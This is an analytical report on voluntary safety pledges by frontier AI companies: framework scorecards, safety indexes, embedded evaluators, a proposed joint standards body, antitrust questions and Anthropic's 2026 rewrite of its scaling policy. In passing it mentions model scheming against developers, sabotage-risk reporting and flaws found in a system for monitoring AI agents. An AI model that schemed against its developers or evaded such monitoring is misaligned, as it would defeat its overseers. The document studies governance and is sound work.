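The gap is largest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow arrangements from other industries. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive with special responsibility for risk. No company scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

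The absolute scores are hard to interpret because Stelling and colleagues compare a new field with industries that have had decades of practice, and they say low scores may be natural at this stage. They also score only whether a commitment appears in the document, so a company could score well on a promise it ignores, or badly despite taking precautions it never wrote down. The gap between 18% and 54% is easier to interpret, because at least one competitor had already written down every practice in the higher figure.

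Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) read one framework much more closely and reached a harsher conclusion. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, they sorted the provisions of the April 2025 version by how strongly each one pushes decision-makers towards an action, from allowing it to requiring it. The framework calls for evaluations of biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. An internal safety group then recommends safeguards. But OpenAI's chief executive can reject these recommendations or decide without the group, and the board "may" reverse the decision. Coggins and colleagues found no provision that requires an evaluation or guarantees a safeguard. They add that the chief executive has even more latitude if a rival has released a dangerous system.

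Coggins and colleagues apply a very strict test. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they observe that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, probably no voluntary policy guarantees anything. OpenAI may also do more than the framework requires. They note that the company tested two of its models for deception, bias and other problems that the framework did not prioritise. Their more specific finding, that one person can overrule the safety group, does not depend on the strict test. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to remove that power.

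### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, graded nine companies in its July 2026 index. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator.

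eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), and OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- to F. The reviewers found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

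The experts graded companies against the experts' own idea of good practice, so a company could fail even if it fully followed its own weak framework. Conversely, a company that weakened a promise and then kept the weaker version would look compliant on a scorecard that used only the current text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasises the index's finding that four leading developers had weakened earlier commitments to pause.

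The rankings also change quickly. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, while the top three had stayed the same.

### How much the companies have in common

If pledges had produced a common standard, every signatory would follow a shared set of practices. The scorecards suggest that this set is small. The lowest of the twelve frameworks' scores on SaferAI's criteria is 8%, so the practices common to all twelve can account for at most 8% of the possible score.

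In Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments, only two of the 30 indicators were satisfied by all 16 companies: joining a forum on safety and reporting what their models can do. Membership of the government's consortium was enough to satisfy the first. Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards the second, since a company that sells a model wants customers to know its abilities.

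It may be unfair to expect Adobe and OpenAI to meet the same standard, because they are in different businesses. The six Forum members are closer rivals, and all six satisfied 13 of the indicators. Three of these concern forums and information sharing, for which membership was enough. Another four concern watermarking, which Anthropic passed by default. That leaves six:

- testing models with an internal red team
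- accepting reports about AI systems in a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws
- reporting what models can do
- stating which uses are inappropriate
- doing safety research
- working to protect children

This is a real common floor, but it leaves out much of what matters most for severe risks. At the end of 2024, the six did not all earn the points for using outside red teams, securing model weights or publishing evaluations of dangerous abilities. Microsoft, for example, had no qualifying report of safety evaluations for the model that Wang and colleagues examined. Amazon's zero for outside red teams is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues note elsewhere that Amazon reported using them but did not give the results. Some of these companies may have followed the missing practices without disclosing them, so the true floor could be higher.

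The Seoul pledge made companies' safety documents more alike in form than in substance. Twelve companies now have roughly the same type of document, which makes comparison possible, but their scores for content still differ by a factor of four.

### Whether a rival could spot a broken pledge

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a company can deter cheating only if it notices the cheating. METR and Mistral's competitors could tell from public websites that Mistral had not published a framework, but most other breaches would be much harder to detect.

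Vague wording is one reason it is hard to tell whether companies kept their pledges. Wang and colleagues' two scorers used the same indicators and read the same kinds of documents, but initially agreed on only 76% of the scores. Two people scoring at random, each awarding points about half the time, would agree on about 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments. Rival companies with a commercial interest in the result would presumably disagree more.

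Companies and outsiders also disagree about what counts as keeping a pledge. Meta presented its public releases about its models as fulfilling the promise to share information. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for those releases because they read the promise as covering only information that is not already public. Salesforce cited its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws, but had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. Neither company was obviously acting in bad faith.

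The frameworks are similarly open to interpretation. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, so, as with the 2026 accord, nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. Companies also publish many revisions without a log of changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a revision is a sensible correction or weakens a promise.

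Asking companies whether they kept their pledges provides only limited evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reports that Anthropic and xAI said in a survey that they had implemented most of their frameworks. Eight months later, the institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its risk thresholds to release decisions. xAI may have changed its practices in between, or it may have interpreted "implemented" more loosely than the reviewers did. A rival could not have told from the survey answer which explanation was right. Reviews by outsiders with access to the company could settle such questions.

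A company can infer little from a rival's silence if companies that keep their pledges rarely publish proof. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B has kept or broken its pledge on model weights. If companies that keep the pledge publish proof one time in five, and companies that break it never do, B's silence lowers A's estimate that B kept it from 50% to 44%. If companies that keep the pledge published proof nine times in ten, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 9%. A norm of disclosure would therefore make even silent companies easier to judge. Wang and colleagues propose something similar, that companies report publicly six months after each pledge on what they have done about every commitment. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its pledges.

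### Whether the pledges caused the behaviour

None of these scorecards can separate the effect of a pledge from everything else that influences a company. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their figures include no scores for companies that didn't sign or for the signatories before July 2023.

The dates of the Seoul frameworks suggest more strongly that the pledge had an effect. Nine signatories published one between August 2024 and March 2025, the period that contained the deadline, and the total then stayed at twelve until at least December. If companies had published only when their own plans required it, there would be no particular reason for the increase to stop just after the deadline. The pledge therefore probably affected when some companies published, and perhaps whether they did. However, some companies may have been preparing for the European Union's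 code of practice, issued in July 2025, which also calls for such frameworks. The pledge alone was also not enough to make every company publish, since eight signatories had no qualifying framework.

The AI Safety Index includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul, so it allows a rough comparison with the signatories. The four highest-ranked companies had all signed, but Alibaba ranked above two signatories, xAI and Mistral, and DeepSeek ranked above Mistral. With only nine companies, this pattern could easily have arisen for other reasons. The institute attributes the ratings of the Chinese companies largely to Chinese regulation, and the leading signatories also have the most money to spend on safety.

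Rescoring the same 16 companies on Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators would show whether their practices have become more similar since 2024. Any change would be harder to attribute to the pledges, because California's law on safety frameworks, which took effect in January 2026, could also have caused it.

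## Whether one company's pledge led others to follow

Scores from a single year cannot show which developers copied others, but the dates of their pledges can rule out some explanations. Frontier developers have twice made similar pledges in quick succession. They began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and in September 2026 two of them promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic made the best-known early pledge both times, so how soon its rivals followed and how closely their pledges matched its own give some idea of its influence.

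### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic built its 2023 policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each of which is a set of safeguards. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to move to the next level, with stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

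In February 2026, Anthropic described what it had hoped the policy would do. Staff would develop safeguards sooner because launching a model would depend on them, and rivals would write similar policies, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". When one of its own models crossed an important threshold, Anthropic also planned to show the evidence to other companies and governments and urge them to act too. It expected to need their help eventually, since some later safeguards, such as stopping misuse by hackers working for a state, looked very hard or impossible for one company to achieve.

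The plan to warn others mostly failed, because an if-then pledge can prompt rivals to act only if someone can tell whether its condition has been met. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It admits that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

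Rivals did write similar policies, however. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (Pistillo, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, 2025). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy and days before the Seoul summit. Nine Seoul signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs later, most of them around the deadline set at the summit.

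METR compared the first three frameworks in August 2024 and found that they shared a basic design. Each developer named dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and said it would test for them. Each planned to tighten security for model weights and strengthen safeguards on use as its models approached the thresholds, and said it would halt if its safeguards were not good enough. The White House commitments of 2023 contain no such thresholds, so by this measure the three companies had moved closer together in under a year.

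However, METR set out to list common elements, and such a list cannot show how much the documents differ. Five months later, Pistillo found differences large enough to make it hard for outsiders to compare the companies' policies. One of OpenAI's thresholds depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making weapons, and reasonable observers could disagree about what that meant. OpenAI's framework also left out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.

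Sixteen months after Anthropic's pledge, the companies had copied an outline but had not yet agreed on what to measure. Pistillo wanted standards bodies to agree on a list of the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous, so that every framework could refer to the same list. The Frontier Model Forum could start the list, and bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization could complete it.

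### Where the idea came from

Political pressure before and after the White House meeting explains why companies wanted to publish something about safety, but not why three of them chose to write about capability thresholds. One possible reason is Anthropic's example. Another is the influence of METR, which published a description of such policies in 2023 and had tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

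Staff also carry ideas between companies. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked at both companies. If OpenAI's staff already knew the idea, Anthropic's announcement may have affected the timing of OpenAI's framework more than whether OpenAI published one. Three months is a short time to write such a policy from scratch, which is weak evidence that OpenAI had already started.

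Companies that published safety frameworks later also had a legal reason to do so. A draft of the European Union's code of practice, which Pistillo quoted in January 2025, already called for such frameworks.

The Seoul summit is harder to classify because it could be a rival explanation or a route by which Anthropic's pledge influenced other companies. Nine companies published their frameworks after they, or companies like them, had promised governments to produce one. As Pistillo points out, the Seoul commitments cover the core elements of the frameworks that already existed, and their drafters may well have taken the idea from those frameworks. If so, Anthropic's pledge contributed indirectly to the later frameworks, even if the companies that wrote them paid no attention to Anthropic. Anthropic similarly thinks its policy helped to inform the principles of the laws in California, New York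 and the European Union.

The timing fits a modest version of Anthropic's claim, in which its policy gave other companies a design to copy, but only its two closest rivals used it before governments asked them to. Governments did so in Seoul, where they requested a document and set a date. Providing the design would be real influence, but unlike Amodei's race to the top, it does not depend on competition for recruits and customers.

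Anthropic also mentions that some other companies have introduced classifiers against biological weapons similar to those it activated in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 safeguards. These classifiers are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Introducing them is better evidence that a company followed Anthropic than publishing a framework, because a classifier takes engineering work and sometimes blocks legitimate users. But a rival whose models had gained the same biological knowledge would have had the same reason to build one.

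### Evaluators inside the company before the pledge

Outside evaluators were already working inside OpenAI before Anthropic pledged to admit them permanently. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, each had one researcher reviewing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. But OpenAI's staff accompanied them, their computers could not leave the building, and they agreed to publish only a broad summary. Three outside researchers also spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

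Anthropic had been moving in the same direction. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company had been building a tiered system of outside reviewers since 2025 and that METR had already reviewed several of its risk reports. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and OpenAI published its findings that August. OpenAI may have been the first to try embedded evaluation, but Anthropic was the first to promise it on broad and permanent terms.

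Many of the companies' employees had meanwhile said publicly that they wanted a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, staff from several frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Early reports counted more than 1,100 signatures, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* counted more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating a slowdown do not yet exist.

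Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. Signatories' comments on the statement's website show that their views differed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred planning to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

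These people signed as individuals, so the statement did not bind any company. But it gave each company's leaders public evidence that senior people at rival companies shared their worry. In the assurance game, that would raise their estimate, *p*, of the chance that a rival will cooperate. The statement also means that some of the agreement that appeared in September predated Amodei's essay.

### The September pledge and the replies

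Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

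Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to admit evaluators. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. According to Nolan, they would also be free to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down if its rivals refused to.

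Giving a few outside evaluators a desk and a laptop puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than delaying a release when its rivals do not. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that AI companies present external evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. Rivals can copy a pledge of this kind more easily than a delay, but for the same reason, making the pledge is weaker evidence that a company would accept a delay.

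The leaders of three rivals responded on the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman agreed about pacing, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, that the details needed work, and that Google DeepMind had recently made its own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces Musk's and Hassabis's posts.

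The executives who replied committed to very different things. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk mentioned no specific policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This puts him closer to disagreeing with Amodei than his first post suggested. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products.

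| Company | Response to the essay | Promised employee-like access in response? | Relevant action by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its chief executive wrote it | Yes, in the essay | Gave six METR staff broad access in October |
| OpenAI | Agreed on pacing | Yes, the same day | Agreed on four narrower assessments in November |
| Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | No | Discussed a joint standards body |
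| xAI | Endorsed it in three words | No | None announced beyond the White House accord |
| Meta | Opposed industry-wide coordination | No | None announced beyond the White House accord |

The White House accord of 29 September covers all five companies, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The accord brought in companies that had not matched Anthropic's pledge, but its terms appear much looser than that pledge's.

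### From promise to access

Anthropic took 33 days to announce that it had given outside evaluators access. On 15 October it said that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is close to what Amodei promised, though it is not yet clear whether the access will be permanent.

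The public promise alone may not have settled these terms. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had also published its own list of conditions, which included private interviews with staff.

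OpenAI took 65 days to announce its programme, which was smaller than the one Altman had promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. None of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the task Amodei had put first.

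Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None had access to the company's internal messages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, had recommended in September that such assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. OpenAI's assessments are fixed projects of six weeks or four months, so they do not meet that recommendation, although the company has said more will follow.

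OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Altman had promised employee-like access without any such qualification, though the reply is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already made this promise, and said that nobody had a good answer.

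OpenAI made its matching pledge in less than a day and had carried out part of it two months later. An insincere company could have replied just as quickly, so the speed of Altman's reply is weak evidence of how strongly Anthropic influenced OpenAI. The promise may still have had some effect. Reporters and former staff judged the November programme by Altman's own phrase, which gave them a more exact standard than they would otherwise have had. By early December, their criticism had not visibly changed the terms.

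OpenAI also had its own reasons to admit evaluators. It had tried the arrangement in July, and politicians were criticising it over the Hugging Face attack. In its November announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it tied the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI might have cited the accord because it committed the company to less, but it might equally have run the same programme if Amodei had never written his essay.

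In November, OpenAI offered less access than Anthropic had given METR a month earlier. If the race to the top worked quickly, OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to match Anthropic. The comparison covers only one month, and OpenAI may yet catch up, but so far other companies seem to have followed Anthropic more in what they promise than in the access they give. By early December, Google, xAI and Meta did not appear to have announced evaluators with comparable access.

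### Why Amodei asked for a law

In November Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He included embedded evaluators even though Anthropic had already let some in and Altman had promised to do the same. He would have had less reason to ask for a legal requirement if he had expected every developer to follow Anthropic's example.

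The September essay had already called on governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's pledge. In June, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his September explanation of how voluntary standards and law fit together. Because passing laws takes time, he thought companies should set standards together in the meantime, and that this would go better if permanent evaluators could verify what each company was doing. He now presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it believes in the rules it proposes for everyone.

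On this view, a pledge is partly a trial run for a law. A legislator who hears that employee-like access would endanger trade secrets can check whether it did at Anthropic. Unlike a race to the top, a trial run can succeed even if no rival copies it.

A trial run is harder to arrange for limits on the pace of development. Amodei suggests that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is close to the three months of testing in the example of companies A and B, and a law would make B wait too. Amodei's request for a law is therefore better evidence of the limits of pledges to slow down than of pledges in general.

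### A joint standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also tried to negotiate common standards directly. The talks began before Amodei's pledge, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, so the pledge cannot have started them, though it may have sped them up. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that people familiar with the talks told CNN a July essay by Hassabis had prompted the discussions.

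Hassabis had proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates brokers under government supervision. Industry would fund the body, government would oversee it and independent experts would staff it. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyberattack skills, biological threats and attempts to get around safeguards. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that he thought submission could later become compulsory.

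The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. OpenAI has confirmed it was discussing safety coordination with the other two, but by early December none of the three appeared to have announced a launch.

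If SAFA opens, it would address several problems that separate pledges have left unsolved. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the working group wants SAFA to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Specifying what existing promises require might do more for convergence than another round of promises, because it could give "testing" the same meaning across companies.

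By cooperating now, the companies may instead be responding to a request, as most signatories did after Seoul. According to the same summary, the White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

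Agreement may also be further off than the plan suggests. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that the companies had not agreed on what the standards should be. SAFA's designers do not expect its first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although they might if those models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies from one country decide the rules for everyone. In the experiments Crawford describes, players usually ignored a suggested outcome that favoured one of them. Companies that had no part in drafting SAFA's standards might likewise ignore them.

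### The dispute over antitrust law

Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver, but he thought the three companies could work together on safety without one. Altman likewise said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting.

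The two companies may be talking about different kinds of cooperation. Lehane was describing current discussions, which seem to concern safety measures rather than an agreement to slow or stop development, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Amodei wants limits on the pace of development. Sharing a method for testing models does not obviously take anything away from customers, but an agreement among the leading developers to delay their next models for three months would.

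A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would settle only the easier question, whether AI companies may share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. A person familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill. As reported, the exemption would not obviously protect a joint delay. Gomez opposes a wider waiver because it would let a small group of companies with similar commercial interests write the rules.

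Public pledges partly avoid this problem. American antitrust law is mainly concerned with agreements between competitors, so a company that announces its own policy and leaves rivals free to copy it runs less legal risk than one that negotiates a joint policy. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to publish its framework in 2023 or to admit METR in 2026. A conditional pledge, such as "We will delay our next model if you delay yours", is riskier because it resembles the offer between two producers that Farrell and Rabin discuss, and an enforcer might treat it as an invitation to collude. Yet in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only a conditional promise gives B a reason to cooperate. An unconditional pledge to slow down may therefore be less effective than a conditional one, even though it carries less legal risk.

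## Pledges withdrawn or made conditional on rivals

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general pledge to hold back any model it could not make acceptably safe. It now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. Anthropic had done more than any other developer to popularise such pledges, so its change is a test of whether developers will keep them under competition.

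### What the old policy promised

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in the GovAI analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

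The pledge always had an exception. At first it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would also urge the US government to regulate. The pledge had therefore depended on rivals, at least on paper, for 16 months before the rewrite.

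Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite reversed Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had nothing similar. Now it starts from a lower level and promises more only if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what a rival is doing. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of having strong safeguards, and Anthropic can find out which is true 40% of the time. Anthropic would have strong safeguards 80% of the time if it relaxed them only when it knew the rival's were weak, but 20% of the time if it adopted them only when it knew the rival's were strong.

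| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, with an exception for careless rivals | No general pledge to pause |
| Security against theft of model weights by states | A requirement for Anthropic's own future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
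| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for being able to do a junior researcher's job, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from recommendations that it thinks the whole industry would have to follow. For example, once AI can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough that even a company's chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own, more modest plan for that stage is to keep records of all critical development work, have AI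 search them for suspicious behaviour, and pursue ambitious security research.

Anthropic also sets itself safety goals, which it publishes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal on 6 October 2026. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has met them.

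Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It can still justify proceeding by arguing that the industry's risks are high but that its own models add little to them. If it does, it must publicly describe how its safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

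### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic abandoned the pledge because it expected competition to make it too hard to keep, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. This is weaker evidence than a pledge broken under actual pressure, but it suggests that a pledge can fail well before anyone has to keep it.

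The ambiguity of its thresholds gave Anthropic a second reason to drop the pledge. A company that is unsure whether it has crossed a threshold can keep such a pledge by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did in 2025, but Anthropic might not be able to build the next set. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Without the required safeguards, uncertainty about the threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause for a danger that might not exist. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

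Anthropic considered keeping the pledge and defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. By February 2026 it thought that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level. Williams and Freund reply that a company that thinks it faces a collective action problem should press harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so, calling in June for the government to have the power to block releases and outlining a law in November. However, critics objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

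### Whether it was ever a commitment

Many people outside Anthropic had understood its pledge to pause as binding. One critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Others say people chose careers partly because of it. To them, removing the pledge broke a promise and was quite different from the adjustments everyone had expected as Anthropic learned more.

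Some critics argue that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. The history of Anthropic's policy gives them some support. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave plausible reasons for both changes. It said that the shorter interval had made staff hurry, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risks in question. But either change could also look like a company weakening a requirement it was about to violate.

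In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends the change. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In reply to critics, he says his earlier writing on if-then commitments was about building agreement that would lead to regulation, and that it generally discussed escape clauses. He was surprised at how few critics could say who had promised them what.

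The record partly supports Karnofsky. Before the rewrite, he suggested in an essay on if-then commitments that a company might stop following its pledge if a developer without one was close to building more capable models. But according to Williams and Freund, the exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only an extreme emergency, which is much narrower than rivals failing to match its safeguards. People who relied on the original text had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from it.

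The appeal to regulation also has a weakness, because a pledge is more useful as a model for a law if legislators think the company means to keep it. The policy's political purpose therefore depended on giving that impression, which Karnofsky regrets. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead would have the same effect. However, they never thought a pause was likely, and on balance they prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

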